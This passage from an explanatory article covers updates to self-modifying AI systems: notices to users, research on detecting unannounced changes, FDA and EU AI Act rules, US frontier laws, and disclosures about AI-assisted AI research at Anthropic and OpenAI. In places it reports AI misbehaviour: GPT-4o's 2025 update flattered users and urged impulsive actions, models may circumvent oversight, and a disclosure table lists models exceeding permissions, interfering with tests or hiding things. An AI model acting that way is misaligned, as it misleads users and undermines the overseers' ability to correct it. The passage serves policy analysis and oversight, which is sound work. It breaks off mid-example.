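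If the shop could predict which cases an update would break, it could list them in a notice. Sheng and Lu tried to predict them from signals such as the new model's confidence and how much its output differed from the old model's. The best signal varied with the task and the update, so the shop has to find the broken cases by running both versions on its own claims.

### Whether people notice by themselves

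Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2023), in *What Lies Beneath*, tested whether people can detect an unannounced update. They asked 252 participants to identify soldiers in American Civil War photographs with the help of a face recognition model. Each participant did eight searches and, after each one except the first, said whether the model had changed. The old model returned 378 candidates on average, while the new one returned 20 and ranked correct matches much higher.

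Participants were right 48.87% of the time, about as often as by chance. They reported a change in 57% of cases where there was one and 62% of cases where there wasn't. Each search used a different photograph or model, so participants had to separate the effect of the model from the effect of the picture. The shop's employees have the same difficulty, because no two claims are alike.

The people also gained little from the better model. They found 63% of the available matches, up from 56%, and wrongly accepted a stranger about as often as before.

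In a second study, ten regular users of a photo identification site could switch between the two models for two weeks. The researchers told them only that one was new. The users made up their own explanations. One thought the old model paid attention to soldiers' caps, and another suspected that the new one could read text in the pictures. Some thought the old model was slower, although both took the same time. Users who are told only "we have updated the agent" are likely to guess in the same way.

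Two of Microsoft's 18 guidelines for designing AI products deal with change. *Guideline 14* advises developers to limit disruptive changes, consider how large and how frequent they are, and avoid new errors on tasks the system previously did well. *Guideline 18* asks developers to tell users about major model updates so that they can adjust their expectations, and warns that a model can get worse in some areas while improving overall. Its example is a fitness tracker that has become better at counting steps on hills and stairs. A notice about something that got worse would have been a more useful example, because that is the kind companies least want to write.

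### GPT-4o in April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version tried to please users by flattering them, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging impulsive actions. Users were in the same position as the refund agent's customers, although OpenAI's staff made the update, not the model itself.

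The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change rewarded the model in training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. The refund agent's Sunday review has a similar weakness, because it also learns from ratings by people who like getting what they want.

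Users noticed the change quickly. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, one person complained that the model called people brilliant, visionary and sometimes even divine, and that a post on Twitter was not enough notice.

OpenAI's tests before release had mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. No test measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results and released it. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

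In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised users more control over the model's default behaviour. In a blog entry titled *2nd May 2025*, Willison (2025) recalled calling that account "relatively thin" and compared the longer one that followed to a good report on a service outage.

In its longer account, OpenAI admitted that it hadn't announced the update because it expected the effect to be subtle, and that its release notes had said too little. It promised to announce changes to ChatGPT's models whether or not they seemed subtle, and to describe known limitations even for small updates. These measures would have improved communication but would not have prevented the surprise, because OpenAI did not know about the flattery when it released the update. A notice on 24 April could still have mentioned the testers' unease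 and told users where to report odd behaviour.

### When to notify and what to say

An agent that edits itself every Sunday could produce 52 notices a year, and people would soon stop reading them. The shop can keep every change in a log that anyone may consult and send notices only to people who need to do something differently:

| What changed | Who should hear, and when |
|---|---|
| What a customer must provide or can receive | That customer, when she makes a claim |
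| Mistakes have moved into cases that employees leave to the agent | Those employees, before the change takes effect |
| A new tool, permission or payment limit | Everyone who supervises the agent, before the change takes effect |
| An urgent repair or a rollback | Affected employees and customers at once, with anything they should recheck |
| Wording, with no measured effect on decisions | Nobody; an entry in the log is enough |

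For the second row, the shop can calculate compatibility separately for each kind of claim. It also needs to run the old version twice to account for variation between runs. If the old version repeats only 96% of its own correct decisions, a compatibility of 95% for the new version is no reason to alarm anyone.

Each new version should be compared with the one described in the last notice. Suppose each weekly edit makes 2% of the remaining correct decisions wrong, and no later edit fixes them. After ten weeks, $0.98^{10}$, or about 82%, of the original correct decisions remain, although no single week's change looked important. Releasing harmless edits together once a month would also reduce the number of notices, but repairs shouldn't wait for the next batch.

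A notice can be much shorter than the explanation that the reviewer received. For the employees, it might read (the figures are invented):

> From Monday, the refund agent will no longer ask for a photo on a customer's first damage claim. In tests on 200 past claims, it made fewer mistakes overall, but it paid 6 claims that it used to refuse correctly. Please check first claims over €30 yourself. We haven't tested what happens once customers learn about the new rule. Please report anything odd to Maria, who can switch the old rule back on.

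The notice starts with the change in behaviour, gives the bad news as well as the good, and asks for one specific action. After a weight update, the notice should also list the kinds of claim the shop compared and ask employees to check more of the agent's work for a while.

The timing of a warning matters because trust can be slow to return. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023) found that as few as five confident but wrong answers reduced people's trust over many later interactions. When the errors affected only one type of question, trust fell for that type. So a specific warning before the first bad refund may keep the employee from distrusting the agent on claims it still handles well.

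*A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) uses the term "update opacity" for users' difficulty in understanding how an update changed a system. It argues that this difficulty can lengthen the period in which people rely on outdated expectations and make avoidable mistakes. To check whether its notice shortened that period, the shop can give employees ten claims and ask which ones the agent will now get wrong.

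### Trust that follows reliability

Telling users that a system has changed can raise their trust in it without making that trust better calibrated. Trust is calibrated when people rely on a system more where it is right and less where it is wrong. Over-reliance means accepting the system's output when it is wrong.

The shop could test three options on 1,000 of the agent's decisions, of which 900 are right and 100 are wrong. The results are invented:

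| Notice | Right decisions accepted | Wrong decisions accepted | All decisions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 720 of 900 | 40 of 100 | 76% |
| "The agent is now smarter and fairer" | 828 of 900 | 65 of 100 | 89% |
| The notice about first claims | 765 of 900 | 20 of 100 | 79% |

The reassuring notice produces the most trust and the most wrong payments. It would probably come out best in a survey that asked employees how much they trusted the agent, so the shop should count right and wrong decisions separately.

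Experiments give little reason to expect that an explanation alone will calibrate trust. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) cites several in which explanations and displays of confidence did not consistently help people rely on an AI appropriately. Feedback on how decisions turned out could affect trust more than making the system interpretable. People also tend to assume that an update is an improvement. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites a study in which users often kept trusting a system after an update made it worse, and another in which merely telling people about an update helped repair trust after failures. Repairing trust this way is dangerous if the update didn't fix the fault.

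*The Belief Update Gate* also distinguishes what people believe about a system from how they use it. An employee may read the notice, agree that first claims have become riskier, and still approve them out of habit. For costly cases, the shop should therefore change the procedure, for example by having the payment screen hold first claims over €30 until someone has looked at them. Regular reports on which payments turned out to be wrong would give employees a better basis for trust than the shop's assurances.

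### Keeping the old version or contesting a decision

One user in the forum thread *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)* asked for a change log before each update and the option to defer or decline the update. The two-week study by Mohanty and colleagues gives some evidence that such a choice would be useful. Users preferred the new model for 54 photographs, the old one for 27 and both for 19. In one case, the old model listed a match in second place that the new one missed.

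Choosing between versions automatically is harder. Sheng and Lu sent the 10% of questions that seemed most at risk back to the old model. This clearly raised accuracy in only one of three trials, by 1.8 points. The gains were limited because the old model also got some questions wrong that the new one would have answered correctly.

Keeping the old version makes most sense when a person's work depends on steady behaviour, the old version has no dangerous fault, and the choice affects nobody else. A writer who prefers last month's assistant meets these conditions, but the shop's customers don't, since each would choose whichever refund rule suited her. Even the writer should have the old version only until a set date, because it won't receive later repairs.

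Customers instead need a way to contest a decision. Microsoft also advises designers to make it easy to correct or recover from an AI system's mistakes. For a refused refund, that means an employee who can review the claim afresh and has the authority to pay it. If the new rule is stricter, the old rule should still apply to claims opened before the change.

A customer shouldn't have to show that the agent has changed, because she sees only her own claim and, as Mohanty and colleagues found, people can't reliably tell when an agent has changed. The shop can check by running the contested claim through the previous version. If the two versions reach different decisions and the employee agrees with the old one, the shop should look for other customers whose claims the new version refused for the same reason, including those who never complained.

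## What the law requires when a deployed system changes itself

If the refund agent were a medical device in the United States, its maker couldn't simply let it rewrite its rules every Sunday. The regulator would have examined and approved one version, but by Monday patients would be dealing with a different one. Reviewing each edit would take the regulator far longer than a week, but if it approved edits automatically, its first examination would be pointless.

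The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the European Union let a maker describe some changes in advance, so that the original assessment covers them. California, New York and Illinois require the largest developers to publish reports about new and changed models, but don't approve the models.

None of these laws is aimed at the refund agent itself. It isn't a medical device, the EU doesn't treat refunds as a high-risk use, and the shop didn't train the underlying model. Ordinary consumer law still applies to its refunds, but it takes other examples to show how the special rules work.

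### The FDA's predetermined change control plan

A predetermined change control plan sets out which changes a manufacturer may make to a device later and how it will test each one. The manufacturer submits the plan with its application to sell the device. If the FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without applying again (*Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, 2025). The FDA proposed the idea in 2019, and Congress later gave it a legal basis in Section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The FDA issued the current guidance on 18 August 2025.

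The plan has three parts. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), the previous edition, describes them as follows:

- **The description of modifications** lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make. "Improve the software over time" would be too vague, because nobody could test whether a given change fits it.
- **The modification protocol** explains how the manufacturer will develop, test and install each change. It covers the management of data, retraining, the evaluation of performance, and the update itself. The manufacturer also has to show which parts of the protocol apply to which change.
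- **The impact assessment** weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the manufacturer will limit the risks. It should consider how the changes affect each other as well as what each one does alone.

The last point matters because gains from separate changes may not add up, as happened in Lin and colleagues' tests. A manufacturer that tested each of four planned changes only against the original device could miss this.

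The FDA also wants the label to state that the device has a plan, so that users expect updates to affect its performance, its inputs or the way they use it. After a change, the manufacturer should revise the label to describe the change and the device's current performance. Section 515C allows the FDA to require suitable labelling as part of a plan, but FDA guidance alone is not legally binding. MedDeviceGuide, an industry guide, nevertheless presents informing users as a legal duty.

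### A change inside a plan and a change outside it

Suppose a company sells software that marks chest X-rays of adults that may show a collapsed lung, so that a radiologist looks at them first. When the FDA authorised it, the software caught 90% of collapsed lungs and wrongly marked 15% of the other X-rays. (The device and all its figures are invented.)

The company's plan allows it to retrain the software twice a year on X-rays of adults to reduce false alarms. A new version must still catch at least 90% of collapsed lungs overall and at least 87% among women, among men and among patients over 70. It may wrongly mark no more than 15% of the other X-rays.

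In spring, a retrained version catches 91% of collapsed lungs and wrongly marks 10% of X-rays without one, and it meets the standard for every group. In a hospital with 1,000 X-rays, 50 of which show a collapsed lung, false alarms fall from about 143 to 95. Because this change is within the plan, the company doesn't need a new application. It installs the new version, keeps the test results and revises the label.

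The autumn version catches 93% overall but only 82% among women. The plan covers this kind of change, but the version failed the protocol. The company therefore has to record the failure and keep the spring version, even though the spring version's overall rate is lower.

The company then discovers that the software catches 95% of collapsed lungs in children and wants to sell it to children's hospitals. The plan covers only adults, and this change would alter who the device is for, so the company needs a new submission, however good the results are. It can include the results as evidence in that submission.

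The FDA's ordinary rules for modified devices cover smaller changes outside a plan, and the manufacturer must decide whether a change is significant enough to require a new submission. The guidance includes a flowchart for making that decision (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

### Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act treats some uses of AI as high-risk, including hiring, education and access to essential services, as well as AI in certain regulated products. Before selling a high-risk system, its provider, usually the company that developed it, must complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements for matters such as data quality, accuracy and human oversight. For most high-risk uses outside regulated products, the provider does the assessment itself.

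Article 43(4) of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. Article 3(23) defines this as a change after the system went on sale that the first assessment didn't foresee or plan, and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. The provider can only know that an unplanned change does neither by checking, and SysArt, a commercial vendor, concludes that every model update and prompt change needs such a check.

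The Act makes an exception for systems that continue to learn while in use. A change doesn't count as substantial if the provider determined it in advance and described it in the technical documentation. Point 2(f) of Annex IV requires a detailed description of the planned changes and of the technical measures that keep the system compliant. According to Recital 128, an explanatory passage in the Act, the exception covers systems that automatically adapt how they carry out their functions, provided the original assessment examined those changes.

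This resembles the FDA's plan, but the Act contains much less detail about what a good description looks like. A provider might write, for example, that an agent for screening job applications may adjust the importance of each listed skill by up to 10% a month. That sounds strict, but the adjustments can compound. After a year of increases, a skill could count for

$$1.10^{12} \approx 3.1$$

times as much as in the version that the provider assessed. Each step would be within the description, although the result might rank applicants quite differently. A safer description would also limit the total distance from the assessed version and require fixed tests for unfair treatment after every adjustment.

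The Act leaves open who is responsible when a system changes itself at a customer's site. A deployer (an organisation that uses the system) takes on the provider's duties if it makes a substantial modification. Suppose the hiring agent learns a new rule from the decisions of a hospital that uses it. The hospital supplied the data, but the provider built the procedure that turned the data into a rule. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) discusses both substantial modification and the division of responsibility along the supply chain. Until a regulator or court decides who is responsible, the provider and deployer would be wise to settle the question in their contract.

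### Logs, instructions and the postponed dates

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify situations that could lead to a substantial modification, so a self-modifying system should log its own changes as well as its decisions. However, the Act generally requires companies to keep these logs for only six months, and an auditor tracing how a rule changed over two years needs older entries. Providers must keep the technical documentation for ten years, which makes it a better place for the change record.

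Under Article 13, the instructions for deployers must describe the changes that the provider determined in advance and explain how to collect and interpret the logs. The hospital's recruiters would learn from these instructions that the agent may adjust the importance of skills, but not that it did so last Monday. Article 13 also does not require the provider to inform job applicants. A provider that complies fully would still need the kind of notice that the shop wrote for its employees.

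These duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates:

| High-risk system | Rules apply from |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, such as those for hiring or education | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems built into regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

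SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* points out that the cut-off dates for systems already on the market also moved. Such systems generally stay outside the high-risk rules unless their design changes significantly after the relevant date. A self-modifying system might therefore bring itself under those rules. If the hiring agent goes on sale in 2026 and redesigns its own selection process in January 2028, its provider could need a conformity assessment that it never prepared. The provider might not notice unless somebody is comparing the versions.

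### Updating reports on general-purpose models

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, the large models on which many agents run. Developers can use the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) to show that they meet these rules. In its safety and security chapter, developers of the most advanced models commit to writing a model report, in which they assess severe risks and explain why they consider these risks acceptable.

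Under Measure 7.6, a developer must update the report if it has reason to believe that something has seriously weakened that explanation. Further training, new tools, more computing power at the time of use, or a serious incident could weaken it. For its most capable models, the developer must provide an updated report at least every six months unless an exception applies, such as when the model hasn't changed. Each update includes a changelog describing how and why the report changed.

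Including tools is sensible, because Shao and colleagues found that agents became less safe through tools and memory while the weights stayed the same. The timing is harder to apply to self-changes. If a *deliberate* change to the model makes an update necessary, the developer must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. Otherwise it has a reasonable time to do so after learning of the problem. When a model retrains itself every night, its developer deliberately runs the process but doesn't choose any particular result. Treating each result as deliberate is the safer interpretation, since a developer could otherwise gain time by automating its decisions.

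A company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model rarely takes on these duties. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission suggested that the company should take them on if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The shop's monthly training on refund conversations would use far less.

### California, New York and Illinois

The three state laws cover frontier models, which they define as general-purpose models trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. Most duties fall on large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws a de facto national standard because they share a basic design.

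They differ in their dates and in how much outside checking they require:

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Registration 1 January 2027; safety framework and audits 1 January 2028 |
| New or substantially modified model | Public report by the time of release | Public report by the time of release | Public report by the time of release, with machine-readable risk summaries |
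| Risks from internal use | Confidential summary every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | Confidential summary every three months | Confidential summary every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
| Critical safety incident | Report within 15 days | Report within 72 hours | Report within 72 hours |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |

As of October 2026, only California's law is in effect. New York amended its law in March to bring it closer to California's (Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026), and Illinois followed with its own law in July.

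The public report contains basic facts such as the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the involvement of outside evaluators. Catastrophic risk here means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack carried out without human oversight. These summaries would not need to mention an update that made a model ruder or less accurate at arithmetic.

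The phrase "substantially modified" matters most for self-change, and the laws leave its meaning largely to developers. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), AGORA's copy of the enacted text, requires a large developer to publish a safety framework that describes how it decides when a model has changed enough for a new report. New York and Illinois have the same rule. A developer could set a high threshold and disclose few updates. But it must follow the framework it publishes, and it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of any material change to the framework.

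The definition of a frontier model counts later training as well as the original run. Suppose a model took $8 \times 10^{25}$ operations to train and then retrains itself every month with another $2 \times 10^{24}$. After ten months the total is exactly $10^{26}$, and the eleventh round makes it a frontier model. Rule edits, stored notes and new tools add nothing to this total, however much they change what the system can do.

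The laws also distinguish releasing a model from using it internally. A company that lets a model improve itself internally doesn't have to publish a report until it releases the result. It still has to assess catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight, and send summaries of those assessments to the state. The summaries are confidential, so the public learns little about a model's changes to itself before release unless the company discloses them voluntarily.

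Only Illinois requires an independent audit. An early version of California's bill would have required one starting in 2030, according to CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), but legislators removed that requirement. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor must have no financial interest in the developer, and the developer can't make payment depend on the findings. The developer must give the auditor access to all material reasonably necessary for the audit, and must publish a redacted version of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

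The audit covers the developer's compliance and internal controls. The auditor could check whether the company applied its own definition of a substantial modification to every update, which would make a vague definition harder to exploit. The law doesn't require the auditor to test the model or check whether the company's explanation of a change is true.

California and Illinois prohibit developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. A developer that copies a model's own account of a change into its report without testing the account could have trouble defending the statement as reasonable, because such accounts are often wrong.

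### Three kinds of self-change under each law

The table covers an agent that edits its own rules, one that retrains its weights, and one that revises its improvement procedure. For each, it shows the likely legal result if the agent is a medical device, a high-risk system in the EU, or a frontier model under the state laws. No court seems to have ruled on any of these cases.

| Self-change | FDA | EU high-risk rules | State laws |
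|---|---|---|---|
| Edits its own rules | Allowed if the plan describes this kind of edit and the new version passes the protocol | Allowed if planned; a new assessment if unplanned and it affects compliance or purpose | A report only if the developer's own definition counts the edit |
| Retrains its weights | The same test; plans suit this case best | The same test; the exception for learning systems suits this case best | A report if the released model is substantially modified |
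| Revises its improvement procedure | Usually a new submission, because the authorised plan has changed | Unclear until behaviour changes; the exception probably no longer protects later changes | Internal risk summaries; a public report only after release of a substantially modified model |

Which component changed is a poor guide to the legal result, because two edits to an agent's rules can have different legal effects. The hiring agent might reword its questions to applicants without affecting who gets an interview. Or it might add one line that lowers the score of anyone with a gap in employment. That line could disadvantage people who took time off to care for children, so it would probably affect compliance even though the model is the same. Neither edit is likely to matter under the state laws, since neither makes a catastrophe more likely.

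The Code of Practice treats the same cases according to how they affect the developer's risk assessment. It gives retraining as an example of a reason to update a model report. Rule edits also qualify if they materially change what the model can do or how people use it. The examples don't mention a new improvement procedure, but the developer would have to consider whether its earlier reasons for accepting the risks still hold.

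The AI Act is hardest to apply when a system revises the procedure it uses to improve itself. Suppose the hiring agent's monthly review stops checking whether the agent's changes to itself disadvantage women. On the day of the revision, the agent still ranks every applicant as it did the day before, so the provider could argue that the revision has not affected compliance.

The better view is that the revision matters immediately. The Act requires the provider to manage risks throughout the system's life, and this check was one way the provider did so. The provider's documentation also described the check as a way to keep later changes compliant. Without the check, that description is false, and the provider can no longer rely on the exception for planned changes. The Act requires the Commission to write guidelines on substantial modification, and it could settle this point there.

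### Where advance description stops being possible

A plan can name an exact change, such as replacing one rule with another, or set limits, such as allowing skill adjustments of up to 10%. The loosest kind of plan describes only a procedure and permits any change that passes a stated test. Nobody can predict what the system will change under such a plan, so the regulator is in effect approving the test.

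This can still work if the test is good and the system can't alter it. But a test chosen for known changes may miss the effects of unexpected ones. The company with the X-ray software knows that retraining could make the software work less well for women, so it tests for that. If the software could also write itself new tools, the company would have to anticipate what those tools might do, even ones nobody has thought of yet.

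A plan cannot describe the system's changes in advance once the system can rewrite the test or the procedure that applies it, because the plan would then have to describe every future plan the system might adopt.

Regulators disagree about how to respond, partly because they are trying to prevent different harms. The FDA accepts that medical AI is developed iteratively and wants to spare manufacturers unnecessary applications, but only if it can still be reasonably confident that the device is safe and effective. It therefore asks manufacturers to specify the changes they plan to make, and it reviews revised plans again. The EU's position is similar, since Recital 128 protects only changes that the original assessment examined.

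California's legislators relied more on reporting after the event. In SB 53's opening findings, they argued that prompt incident reports would let the government respond if AI developed advanced capabilities that could threaten the public. They also wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies. This approach doesn't require anyone to predict a self-change, so it can cover changes to how a system improves itself. But the state may not learn of a dangerous change until it has caused harm.

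Developers reasonably object that fixed plans exclude improvements nobody foresaw, and Hyperagents acknowledges a similar limit in its own design. This is a good argument for allowing laboratory experiments with looser restrictions, but it is much less persuasive for a system that reads X-rays or ranks job applicants, where people bear the risk that a supposed improvement turns out to be a mistake.

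For systems like these, the FDA's boundary is the most workable. The system may change whatever the plan covers, but people keep control of the plan, the tests and the approval of new procedures. Developers in the EU who want to go beyond this boundary will be able to do so under supervision in a regulatory sandbox, where they can develop and test a system with guidance from the authorities. According to the Future of Privacy Forum (2026), every member state must have at least one sandbox operating by 2 August 2027. A developer could use a sandbox to compare an old and a new improvement procedure before the new one affects a real applicant.

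## What AI developers disclose when their models help build the next ones

State laws let companies keep most of what happens before a release confidential, so the public depends on what developers choose to publish about how they build new models. Existing models now do a growing share of the work of building new ones. At Anthropic, for example, Claude writes code and runs experiments under human supervision to help build the next Claude. If the company's models and its research process are counted as one system, that system is changing itself, even if no single model edits its own weights.

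These changes are harder to follow than the refund agent's because a new model can result from thousands of decisions, some made by people and some by models, and an outsider sees only the finished model.

### The companies' own figures

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its own software in May. Before February 2025, the share had been in the low single digits. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* repeated the figure, while The Decoder's headline put it at over 90%. Neither figure shows who decided that the code was needed, or whether the person who approved it understood it.

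Anthropic also said that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, used this figure to estimate the effect on research. Assuming that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, he found that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output under every economic model he tried. Some of his colleagues disagree, and Claude checked his mathematics, but no person besides Kwa did. The assumption is also open to doubt, since a model may write more lines to do the same job.

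Faster coding also shifts the delay to review. Suppose a change takes six hours to write and two to review. If a model makes the writing ten times faster, the total falls from 8 hours to 2.6, so the work is only about three times faster, and review takes 77% of the time. The Next Web reports that human code review has become the constraint at Anthropic. The pressure to save time therefore falls on review, the step in which a person is supposed to understand the change.

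A second figure comes closer to measuring who makes the decisions. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. The figure covers work that Anthropic grades AL4, meaning Claude leads under human supervision. Anthropic noted that it used its own models as raters.

Errors by such raters could matter a lot. If Claude really led 20% of the work, and the raters misjudged one task in ten of either kind, the measured share would be

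$$0.20 \times 0.90 + 0.80 \times 0.10 = 26\%.$$

A constant error of that size can't explain the rise, because February's figure would then also have been at least 10%. But the error may have grown as the work became harder to classify, or changed with the model that did the rating. Anthropic could settle this by having people grade a random sample from both months and publishing how often their grades matched the models' ratings.

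In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI said that by its own measurements it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the work and set the research priorities. According to Help Net Security, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed human intervention. OpenAI is aiming for an automated researcher by March 2028.

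### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Outsiders have checked few of these claims. In May, METR (2026) reviewed what Anthropic's February risk report said about automated research and found that the evidence didn't adequately support the company's conclusion. Among other problems, Anthropic's report cited a staff survey that provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions.

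METR then had much more direct access to the evidence. From 12 August to 29 October, it examined how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, and on 5 November it published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's list of the data it could see, which included test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and training efficiency, counts of merged code, staff surveys and internal documents on autonomous research. METR also interviewed about 15 key employees. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld relevant information that it considered too sensitive.

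The main evidence that METR could publish is a trend in an index that Anthropic builds from many benchmark scores. METR found that the index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez summarises the argument that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted so long. METR's best guess, which it calls very uncertain, is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

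The published estimates measure different things, so they shouldn't be averaged:

| Measure | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Benchmark trend in Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times the earlier rate |
| Benchmark trend with newer, unreleased models | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's overall judgement of progress on well-specified tasks | About 2 times (1.3 or 3 would not surprise it) |
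| Productivity reported by Anthropic staff with the best internal model | About 12 times |
| Change in the value of their work reported by 349 technical workers in another METR survey | 1.4 to 2 times (median) |

METR treated the staff's answers as very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The answers came from informal Slack polls, and when one person works faster, the whole company doesn't speed up by the same amount. The first two rows matter more for disclosure. The newest models had not yet been released outside the company, so anyone who relied on the Haiku system card would have got a lower estimate.

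The estimate of about 2 could be wrong in either direction. The index covers tasks that are easy to verify, and the earlier growth rate may have been unusually low, which would exaggerate the acceleration. But some growth rates have risen further in recent months. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR's team disagreed among themselves, but thezvi notes that the team had not expected much acceleration. That makes it hard to argue that they found acceleration because they were looking for it.

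### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended on the missing material. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The redactions included most of the reasoning behind the 80% estimate and the analysis of what might slow progress down. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and acknowledged that the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than is ideal.

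Readers can therefore see the evidence that Anthropic's progress has accelerated, but not most of the evidence for what caused it. This is like an entry in a change record that gives the complete before and after states but leaves the evidence field almost empty. METR's judgment deserves some trust because it saw the evidence and took no payment, but other experts can't check the attribution to AI for mistakes using the public version.

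The missing evidence also bears on what Anthropic has promised to do. Its safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic reaches this threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and automation is a plausible cause of it. Rodriguez says that by then Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development.

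In August, Anthropic said it had not reached the threshold. In the filing for its stock market launch, it said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the full version, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Because the estimate could be anywhere between 1.3 and 3, honest people can disagree about whether progress has doubled. It is a problem that Anthropic itself decides whether it has crossed the threshold, since its duties depend on the answer.

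### What a useful disclosure would contain

METR's assessment covers one company over 11 weeks. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation RAND, found no systematic reporting on how much AI research is automated, how much computing power goes to AI-directed experiments, or how much of a model's improvement comes from AI-generated ideas. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* had similarly concluded that the evidence depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies. In October, TIME called a report on how AI companies are pursuing self-improving AI "a rare look" in *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race* (Perrigo, 2026).

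Sources define the central term, "recursive self-improvement", differently. Sarma and colleagues use it for AI systems that contribute to their own improvement, which has already begun. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reserves it for a system that designs and develops its successor without any human intervention. That apparently hasn't happened yet, since Sarma and colleagues say that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors.

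In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, Jackson treats this as a question of thresholds: how to tell routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement, and which configurations call for stronger safeguards. Someone applying such a threshold would need to know which decisions models make and which ones people can still stop, and the share of merged code doesn't show either.

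A useful disclosure would cover five things:

| Subject | What the developer should report |
|---|---|
| Share of work by stage | Separate figures for choosing questions, designing experiments, writing code, interpreting results and deciding what goes into the next model, with the error rate of whoever did the rating |
| Approval | How many changes to training a named person approved in advance, how many only an automatic test checked, and who can approve the most important ones |
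| Unexplained changes | How many accepted changes nobody could explain, and what the company did about them |
| Incidents | Cases in which a model exceeded its permissions, interfered with a test or hid something, and how long it took people to notice |
| Outside access | Who examined what and for how long, who paid them, and what the company withheld |

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes several measures that developers could disclose, including how researchers spend their time, how often AI systems subvert oversight, and how much of the research budget goes to capital rather than labour. The budget split is a good check on the other figures because accountants record spending for other purposes and nobody has to judge who "led" a task.

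A quarterly statement from an invented company might read:

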